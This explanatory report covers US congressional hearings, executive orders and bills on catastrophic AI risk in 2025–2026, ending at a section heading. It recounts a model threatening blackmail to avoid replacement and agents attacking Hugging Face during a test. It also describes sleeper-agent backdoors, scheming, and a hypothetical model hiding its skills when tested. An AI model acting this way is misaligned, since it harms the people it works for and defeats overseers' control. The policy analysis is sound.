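# Bipartisan Interest in Catastrophic AI Risk in the US Congress, 2025–2026

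## The federal retreat of 2025 and how Congress acts

In 2025 and 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress held hearings, wrote bills and amended the annual defense bill to address the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Meanwhile, the White House was dismantling much of the existing federal AI safety policy. The 119th Congress, which sits from January 2025 to January 2027, has Republican majorities in both the House and the Senate. Republican members who wanted binding safety rules were usually at odds with a president of their own party. The strength of members' interest is hard to judge from how much they talked about the risk, because American legislators can voice a concern in many ways that commit them to very little.

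### The dangers in question

Members of Congress use "catastrophic risk" to mean the chance that an AI system causes mass death or comparable damage, or enables a person to do so. Each bill sets its own threshold for how much harm counts. Members worry mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

Such harm could come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. For example, a model might copy itself onto computers outside the company that built it and hide the copies from the engineers. AI-enabled weapons risk requires a person who intends harm. A model might guide someone with no laboratory training through making a pathogen or a nerve agent, or fill gaps in a hostile group's knowledge of nuclear weapons. In a cyberattack, attackers might use a model to find and exploit flaws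 in hospital or power grid software faster than defenders can repair them.

Both worries were already part of federal policy before 2025. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), singled out AI models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation."

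### What the White House removed and what it kept

The strongest part of Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected their models' weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) from theft. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behavior, including any results on whether a model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself. Until the Commerce Department wrote a finer definition, these rules applied to any model above a compute threshold, set at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reporting duty did not give officials the power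 to stop a dangerous model's release.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and actions. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is less than two pages long and does not mention weapons or loss of control. He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with that policy. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

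In June the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute, a small body within the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had tested frontier models under Biden. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said, and CAISI also took on the task of guarding American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. But it kept much of the institute's work. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Lutnick's examples do not include evasion of human control, which Biden had named alongside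 weapons and cyberattacks.

The advisers' plan, published by the White House as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), followed in July. They called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," and most of the document concerns faster adoption, data centers and exports. But near the end, they warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for those risks. They also wanted every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and they wanted this requirement enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation.

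The plan kept a weaker form of the concern about losing control of AI. It acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and recommended that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency run a research program on interpreting and controlling AI systems. The stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake. This treats control mostly as a matter of reliability for the military. Still, LawAI, a legal research group, counted the recommended research among the parts of the plan likely to help security at the frontier.

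The retreat removed a legal duty but kept the testing, which companies could decline. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which an advocacy group published in June 2025, Chris MacKenzie relayed the view that the institute's survival under a new name reflected bipartisan support from lawmakers. The group had an interest in saying so, and the Commerce Department did not give that reason in its own announcement.

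In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators could see what the models were able to do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented the agreements as part of a White House turn toward safety. In June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government 30 days of access to new models before other trusted partners receive them. A model's cyber capabilities determine whether the order covers it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was more reserved about how much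 had changed. It described an apparent shift since Biden from AI safety (for example, aligning systems with human values) to AI security (for example, protecting them from attack), and noted that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers do not take part.

In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as a tiny division that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. One commerce secretary reshaped the center by announcement, and another can do so again unless Congress writes the center into law.

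Congress also has a power over the states that the White House lacks. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject. This power, called preemption, matters for catastrophic risk because states can impose safety duties on AI companies when Congress does not, and a federal statute can then erase those duties without replacing them. The White House's July plan stopped short of preemption. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain federal funds, and it accepted the states' right to pass "prudent laws." The moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for a period of years, went further. So did the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump's December order.

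### One bill's path

Suppose a Republican and a Democratic senator want to close the gap in voluntary testing. They write a bill requiring any company that trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to let CAISI test it for weapons risks before release. Introducing the bill takes little effort. A senator files the text, the bill gets a number, and other senators may add their names as cosponsors. Members introduce thousands of bills in every Congress.

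The Senate then refers the bill to the committee that handles its subject, here probably the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which oversees NIST. The chair, always a member of the majority party, decides whether the committee acts on the bill. If so, the committee may hold a hearing, where company executives, researchers or officials testify and answer senators' questions. A hearing does not change the law, and committees often hold hearings on a subject without ever advancing a bill on it.

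A markup is a working session in which committee members go through a bill's text, offer amendments and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. It separates bills with some backing from the large majority that have only sponsors. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law. The vote only moved the bill out of committee.

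The testing bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but senators can debate most bills without limit, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans began the 119th Congress with 53 seats, so even a bill that every Republican supported needed seven votes from outside the party, and a bill that split Republicans needed more. The majority leader must also be willing to give the testing bill floor time, which a determined opponent can stretch to days.

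If the bill passes the Senate, it goes to the House, where a different committee and different leaders decide whether it advances. The House works by majority vote and can move fast when its leaders want it to. Both chambers have to pass identical text, so any change the House makes goes back to the Senate or into a negotiation between the two. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Any bill unfinished when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

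### Two ways around it

Few bills become law that way, so experienced members look to attach their text to a bill that Congress treats as must-pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. A member may offer the text as an amendment in committee or on the floor, or persuade the negotiators to include it in the final compromise. The testing bill then doesn't need 60 votes of its own, because senators who dislike it would have to block the whole defense bill to stop it.

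Congress has made AI policy through a defense act before. It enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2021, and the House Science Committee (2026) cites both acts side by side in its briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing. Trump vetoed that defense act over unrelated matters, and Congress overrode the veto. Executive orders by both Biden and Trump define artificial intelligence by citing the same clause of the US Code, which comes from the 2020 initiative act.

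Passing AI provisions through the defense act has drawbacks. A provision must survive negotiations among a few senior members, any of whom may trim it, and it fares best if it concerns the military. And because the act runs well over a thousand pages, a senator's vote for it is almost no evidence of their view on an AI clause.

The Senate can also pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a roll call or a record of each senator's position. A senator asks that the bill pass, and if nobody objects, it passes immediately. Party leaders usually check with every office beforehand. A single senator can block the request by objecting and does not have to persuade anyone else. Passage can mean that senators agree with the bill or only that most of them did not care enough to object.

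### What each act costs a member

These procedures explain why a count of speeches and bills is a poor measure of commitment. The political scientist David Mayhew, in *Congress* (1974), assumed that members want reelection and identified three things they do to get it: advertise their names, claim credit for things the government did, and take positions. He defined position taking as making a public "judgmental statement" on any matter that people active in politics may care about. Mayhew described the member who does this as a speaker rather than a doer, because voters and interest groups reward the stand itself. A senator who warns of runaway AI at a hearing has therefore already gained whatever electoral benefit the warning brings, and keeps it even if the bill dies in committee.

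Members can also easily adjust what they say to suit the audience. On divisive questions, Mayhew reported, a congressional office would prepare one form letter for constituents in favor and another for those against. Sponsoring a bill takes staff time and ties a member to a text that opponents can quote, though the sponsor can still count on the bill not passing. In a recorded vote, a member can no longer choose the question or avoid an answer. Enacting a law is the hardest step, because someone has to use favors and floor time that could have gone to something else, and usually has to give up part of the text.

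This ranking is rough, because a vote for something nearly everyone supports carries less political risk than an unpopular speech, and a law can carry little risk if it only asks an agency for a study. Position taking also does not imply bad faith. Mayhew thought that members in electoral danger may test new issues for other members, and gave the example of Warren Magnuson, a Washington Democrat who took up consumer affairs after a surprisingly narrow win in 1962.

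Later research weakens the electoral premise. Matsusaka (2025) found that a legislator's ideology appears to matter much more on individual roll calls than worry about losing the next election. If so, a vote on AI may be better evidence of what a member believes than of what voters back home want. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, found that voters respond well to members' claims of achievement but seldom hear them. For a subject as specialized as frontier AI, the audience is probably limited to advocacy groups, donors, reporters and AI companies. Mayhew had already seen that such audiences can matter, because they follow committee work closely and have money and volunteers to give.

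Party also affected the political risk of calling for mandatory testing in 2025. Democrats who did so were defending something close to Biden's policy against a Republican president, while Republicans who did so were contradicting the stated position of a president of their own party. The same words are therefore somewhat stronger evidence of conviction when they come from a Republican.

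## What members said in hearings

A committee's chair chooses a hearing's topic and invites most of the witnesses, and the minority party often gets just one. The House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists five witnesses for a June 2025 hearing on AI in government and marks only the security researcher Bruce Schneier as the minority's choice. But members have about five minutes each and can ask about almost anything, so loss of control can come up at a hearing about something else.

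Hearings are decent evidence of which issues members are paying attention to, how they describe them and which outsiders they want to hear from, but not of how they would vote.

### A hearing about beating China

On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the biggest congressional hearing on AI since Trump's return to office. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, had announced that it would examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and secure American dominance (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). All four witnesses were executives at companies that sell AI or the computing behind it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft.

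In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz complained that Biden's order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque." He promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies try out products under relaxed rules. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted the goal ("I am all for winning") and argued that technical standards from NIST would help the US get there faster. Su, Intrator and Smith agreed that the country needed NIST to set standards. Altman thought the standards could help but were not needed. Lima-Strong reported that Altman, who had openly embraced regulation at another Senate hearing two years earlier, also said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous." *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman,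 2025) describes the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

Several senators mentioned catastrophe in passing. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he slept better about "Terminator and Skynet," the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, knowing that these four executives were in charge. He later said, more seriously, that AI, unlike nuclear energy or space technology, could give a non-state group "more power than anyone else," but his question was about attracting investment to America. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, listed technology taking over "the human" among things to watch for, alongside scams.

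John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, told Altman that some people worried about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI systems improve their successors too quickly for people to follow. Altman replied that AI would soon do things "we cannot quite wrap our heads around" and called for humility and some caution. Fetterman compared the witnesses to Edison and ended his questioning.

Cruz asked what should replace a Biden rule limiting exports of advanced chips. Smith said the US could allow exports to secure data centers while prohibiting certain uses, such as designing a pandemic or a nuclear weapon.

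Some of the more pointed questions came afterward in writing. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Altman whether OpenAI still stood by the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and whether its board had a core duty to see that models were tested before release. Altman replied that OpenAI remained committed to the Seoul pledges. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, noted that Altman expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman in general, and asked whether the law should ban such persuasion. Wicker's main worry was left-wing bias in AI systems, but it led him to a real safety question. Altman described the company's guardrails in reply and did not say whether a ban would be a good idea. Written questions get very little publicity, so they are probably slightly better evidence of a member's (or at least a staff member's) real curiosity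 than remarks made on camera.

Cruz finished his questioning by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation or some other form of preemption. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of a single light-touch federal approach, and the other witnesses broadly agreed. Cruz saw state rules as one of the obstacles in a race he believed the country had to win.

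### A China hearing that turned to loss of control

The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing seven weeks later, on June 25, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead." The theme sounded similar, and the chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, opened by describing a new Cold War. The witnesses were different, though: Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official who by then worked for an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network.

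Beall told the committee that the US was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He wanted Congress to set up a classified program to test AI for loss of control and weaponization. Clark expected AI that amounted to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027.

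Clark also described an experiment on Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers had it work as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an executive who was having an affair would soon replace it with another system. In some runs, the model threatened to expose the affair to avoid replacement. Clark said that models from every major lab behaved similarly in such tests. He also said that Anthropic had created an extreme situation and had not seen this behavior in real use.

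This experiment made a bigger impression on members than anything about chips. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, found it disturbing that his computer might turn on him and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, increasingly with help from CAISI. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that such a "sleeper agent" could be hidden in a model, and that one of the company's teams would need about a month to check a single model for one. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

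Dunn had reason to feel that way, because Clark's reassurance depended on companies continuing to publish embarrassing results voluntarily. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses should require outside verification. Clark said it was too early because industry and government first had to agree on the tests, which he hoped they would do within a year.

The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix* showing what he called "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control." He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. The ability to act without human intervention matters for control, but *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) leaves it out, calling AGI a "weakly defined term" for systems that handle increasingly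 complex problems at human level in many fields. Krishnamoorthi said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe." He said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values, but didn't say how anyone would verify that alignment.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, probably asked the best technical question. He began by saying that American innovators would win if government got out of their way. But he also understood that AI systems might soon do their own research and development, and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control." He asked how the US could benefit from this while keeping China from doing the same, and where the red line was. Clark answered that if a system occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor. Beall put the red line at the point where an AGI-level system could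 build its successors. He said government had to be involved in testing by then, and Moran replied, "I absolutely agree."

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether loss of control by any country, "including our own," could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. She was out of time, so she requested written answers.

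Of the 14 members who questioned the witnesses, two Republicans and two Democrats (Dunn, Moran, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda) asked directly about AI systems acting against people or beyond their control. Others focused on smuggled chips, electricity, jobs, and propaganda. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, nevertheless called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history." This may well have been true at the time, but Congress had held few serious discussions of AGI before then. The same commentary criticized members for still being far too preoccupied with beating China.

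The focus on China affected what members thought should be done. Dunn started with an American model and ended by asking about Chinese ones. Moran asked which line the US could not allow the Chinese to cross. If the danger is mainly in Chinese systems, chip controls are a natural remedy, and Congress can restrict China without restricting any American developer. Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda treated American systems as a possible source of the danger too, which points toward testing at home. Clark supported both positions. He asked for more federal testing capacity and said of the blackmail problem that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

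Alarm could also push members to favor faster AI development. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of those present. He concluded that America had to win, and asked two witnesses whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Clark compared safety features to airbags and seat belts, which helped the car market grow. Mahnken thought too much caution was a real threat and doubted that anyone in China was having a similar conversation. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that the US had to win but wanted something like a Geneva Convention to limit the most dangerous uses. Mahnken said the world was very far from such an agreement.

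The hearing also shows why counting words in transcripts would be a risky way to measure concern. Four questioners said "AGI" or "superintelligence": Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat. Torres described superintelligence as a prize, saying that the first country to reach it would likely be the superpower of the century, and he wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Moran never used either term, so a keyword search would include Torres and miss Moran. Searching for "catastrophic" would be no more reliable, since in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, Cruz applied the word to the consequences of losing to China.

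Committee members would soon have to choose between these concerns and the industry's preferences. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Beall ideally wanted federal guardrails combined with preemption of state laws. Clark also wanted a federal framework, but told Moulton that without one, states should still be able to act. Moulton hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes later that week.

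### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

AI-enabled cyberattacks fit more easily into Congress' existing work, because a committee already oversaw the defense of hospitals, pipelines and power grids against hackers. In December 2025 Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, chaired a House hearing on securing AI, cloud computing and quantum technologies. In Rev's *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, he tells members that the subject is "not about slowing innovation" and that security decisions will help determine whether the US remains the sole superpower. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, also opened with the threat from hostile nations. By focusing on foreign attackers, a Republican could take AI danger seriously without criticizing an American company or the president.

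Ogles then held a hearing on offensive cyber capabilities in January 2026 and one on frontier models on June 4. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presented the models as both a help to defenders and a source of more sophisticated attacks. The witnesses included Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence, Jack Cable of the security company Corridor, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026).

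Witnesses repeatedly mentioned how little time AI leaves defenders to patch a flaw. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, speakers also repeatedly distinguished chatbots from agents, which can use tools and move through a company's networks with little human oversight. Agents make the cyberattack problem closely related to loss of control, because they can do damage that nobody told them to do.

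The parties disagreed about the remedy. Trump had signed his order on voluntary government access to new models days earlier. Democrats called the voluntary approach dangerously insufficient, according to Legis1 (2026), a site that covers Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee's Republican majority put the need for American leadership in the headline of its summary, *ICYMI* (2026).

At the China committee's hearing in June 2025, only the witnesses raised biological weapons. Beall warned of "incurable super viruses." Clark said that a model trained to be better at science also gets better at the dangerous parts, much as a talented biologist could make a weapon. He said that careful testing and controls reduced the risk in American models, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed the same risks without those measures. He told Khanna that existing voluntary agreements with the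 government rested on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for some forms of cyberattack.

Members asked no direct questions about the weapons risk that companies and officials were already testing for, but they asked several about the blackmail experiment. This may be because a machine threatening its boss makes a better story, or because Clark had told them the biological risk was manageable. Either way, members' questions are a poor guide to which dangers experts consider most pressing.

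Some chairs also avoided the subject of catastrophe altogether. On March 3, 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help," where industry witnesses discussed health care, manufacturing and robots. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) described this as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios. Interest in extreme risks therefore depended a great deal on who chaired the hearing and was not building steadily across Congress.

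### Hawley's route from chatbots to rogue agents

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, came to the subject through his dislike of large technology companies. In September 2025 he chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on chatbots that had harmed children. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025) features a mother who testified under a false name about what happened to her son after he downloaded Character.AI, an app marketed as safe for twelve-year-olds. The hearing was not about loss of control, but Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) reported that Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called for testing before deployment, a demand that also applies to catastrophic risk.

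Two weeks later Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could sue. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley compared an AI company to the maker of a defective toy car, an argument he used again a year later about a very different kind of harm.

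In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models, during a test. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported that hundreds of agents were involved. Hawley opened the investigation in September, the same week that former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was drawing wide attention with a warning about human extinction. In his letter to Altman, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, Hawley accused the company of having "redacted many important details" and of recklessly continuing its tests. He sent 16 questions and asked for answers by October 1, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

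Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported beforehand that the speakers would include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Hawley held his own hearing on September 30 in the Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had recently held dozens of meetings with members of both parties. Three of the five witnesses came from groups that evaluate AI systems for dangerous behavior or forecast AI development: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The others were Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, and Kurt Gaudette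 of the cybersecurity company Dragos. At Cruz's hearing 16 months earlier, every witness had been a technology executive.

The positions of Hawley's Republican colleagues had changed much less than the choice of witnesses. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Rick Scott of Florida kept returning to the Chinese Communist Party, while Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about AI but said the country must not fall behind. Ashley Moody of Florida came closer to Hawley, asking about transparency and ways to report incidents. The Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews. Andy Kim of New Jersey thought there was a growing understanding that Congress couldn't rely on companies' voluntary commitments. The day before, Trump had met AI executives and praised a set of safety promises as "morally binding."

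Hawley used the hearing to promote a bill he had announced that week but not yet introduced. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley said that if a company recklessly builds a product that crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible." The bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, or to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

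In American law, "reckless" usually means that someone knew about a serious risk and went ahead anyway. If an agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to show what the developer knew beforehand, probably by obtaining its internal test results. It might be harder to prove that a company was reckless if it had tested very little. Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which the hospital would have to prove that the agent caused the damage but not that the developer was at fault. This would help victims but put a considerably heavier burden on companies.

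Ohm also saw a problem with relying on criminal law. Hacking statutes often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. A criminal who sends an agent to rob a bank clearly intends the robbery. But when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, there may be no person with the required intent. People who fear loss of control worry about this second case, and Hawley's clarification would help there only if the final text also dealt with intent. Ohm thought existing state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support some civil claims.

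Liability is also a weak safeguard against catastrophes because no company could compensate for mass death. The threat of lawsuits helps only if it makes developers more careful in advance. Hobbhahn recommended more direct measures. He wanted evaluators embedded with developers while they build models and use them internally, and a requirement to preserve agents' written reasoning so that investigators can see why an agent acted as it did. Blumenthal urged support for an earlier Hawley bill that he had cosponsored, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems.

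## Bills for government testing of advanced AI

The bill that Blumenthal promoted at Hawley's hearing was already a year old. The two senators had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The bill specifies a remedy for loss of control, with definitions, deadlines and a fine, whereas members who raised that worry in hearings could leave the remedy vague.

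Senators Hawley and Blumenthal expressed more alarm in the text of their AI evaluation bill than in their public statements. In the press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley warned about national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal about infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. The bill mentions superintelligence and nationalization, but neither senator brought them up in his statement. A memo they shared with reporters did mention loss of control and weaponization, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*.

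### What S. 2938 would require

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold Biden used for his reporting rule. A company becomes a covered developer if it designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use. A company that takes steps to start the training run is also covered, so its duties begin well before it has a product to sell.

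A covered developer must participate in a new testing program at the Energy Department and give the department any materials it requests and needs for the program. These may include the model's code, training data, weights and detailed information about how the company built it.

The energy secretary would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. Its staff would run standardized, classified tests to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident." Hawley and Blumenthal define the term to include loss of control, scheming (deceiving the people in charge, for example by hiding abilities), weaponization by a US adversary, and threats to critical infrastructure. Their definition also covers a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which laboratory tests of a model could not measure.

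Their definition of loss of control is very broad. Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts, which Clark had described to the House, would qualify because the model pursued goals its operators did not intend. But the definition also covers a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators," so a customer service chatbot that offers a refund against company policy might count too. The broad definition does little harm while the government is only collecting data, but it would matter much more if a later law used it to punish companies.

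The department would have to use red teams about as skilled as sophisticated attackers and try jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) at least as strong as those it expects in the real world. It would also arrange assessments by outside experts where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found, and the department would recommend ways to contain them.

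A developer may not release a covered model unless the developer takes part in the testing and gives the department the information it asks for. The bill sets no safety criteria for the model to meet, so a model cannot fail. Several outlets nevertheless took the ban to mean that the government would have to approve the model. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would submit information for "testing and approval." Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not go on sale until it met required safety criteria.

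For example, suppose a company trains a model using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and gives the department everything it requests. Testers find that the model conceals its hacking skills when it detects signs of a test. They describe this in a classified report, recommend stronger containment and send the company a copy. The company reads it and releases the model the next day. The release would not violate S. 2938, and the energy secretary would have no power to stop it.

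The secretary might still be able to delay a release. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and no limit on requests for more material. It also doesn't define "participate," so the department could argue that a company stops participating if it releases a model during testing. A company would probably dispute this in court, and it isn't obvious who would win.

The ban also applies only to releasing a model outside the company, whether by selling it or publishing its weights, so companies could keep using an untested model internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a ban on release would not have prevented the attack. The duty to participate applies from the start of training, so it could have helped, but only if testers had examined the agents in time.

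The secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. If the program took its full 90 days to start, this would leave about nine months to gather evidence. The plan would have to cover standards, certification, licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and be updated every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

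Another clause requires the department to develop options for managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." The clause does not authorize the government to take over a company, but it is a striking proposal from a Republican senator. The bill also sets a lower bar for superintelligence than Beall, who meant AI far more capable than any person. Under S. 2938, a system qualifies if it can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Krishnamoorthi would have described most of these abilities as AGI.

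### A million dollars a day

A company that breaks either duty or the ban would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as high enough to hurt even the largest companies and keep them from treating fines as a cost of doing business.

The bill's minimum fine would be small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. That is about $185 million a day, so the minimum daily fine would be about 0.5% of revenue. In the same quarter of 2025, when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, or about $15 million a day, and the same fine would have been between 6% and 7%. The bill has no provision for adjusting the minimum. It also sets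 no maximum, so the actual fine could be larger, but it doesn't specify who would set the amount or how.

For a company that sells access to its models, the ban on release would hurt much more than the fine. If a new model were going to bring in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, holding it back would cost the company about $37 million a day. The bill attaches no other penalty to the ban, so a company could in theory release the model anyway and pay the fine, but corporate customers, cloud providers and investors would probably avoid a product that federal law prohibits. The ban is weaker against a developer that gives its model away, because that developer has no sales to lose and cannot take back the weights once it has published them.

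### The 2024 bill had more power and a narrower scope

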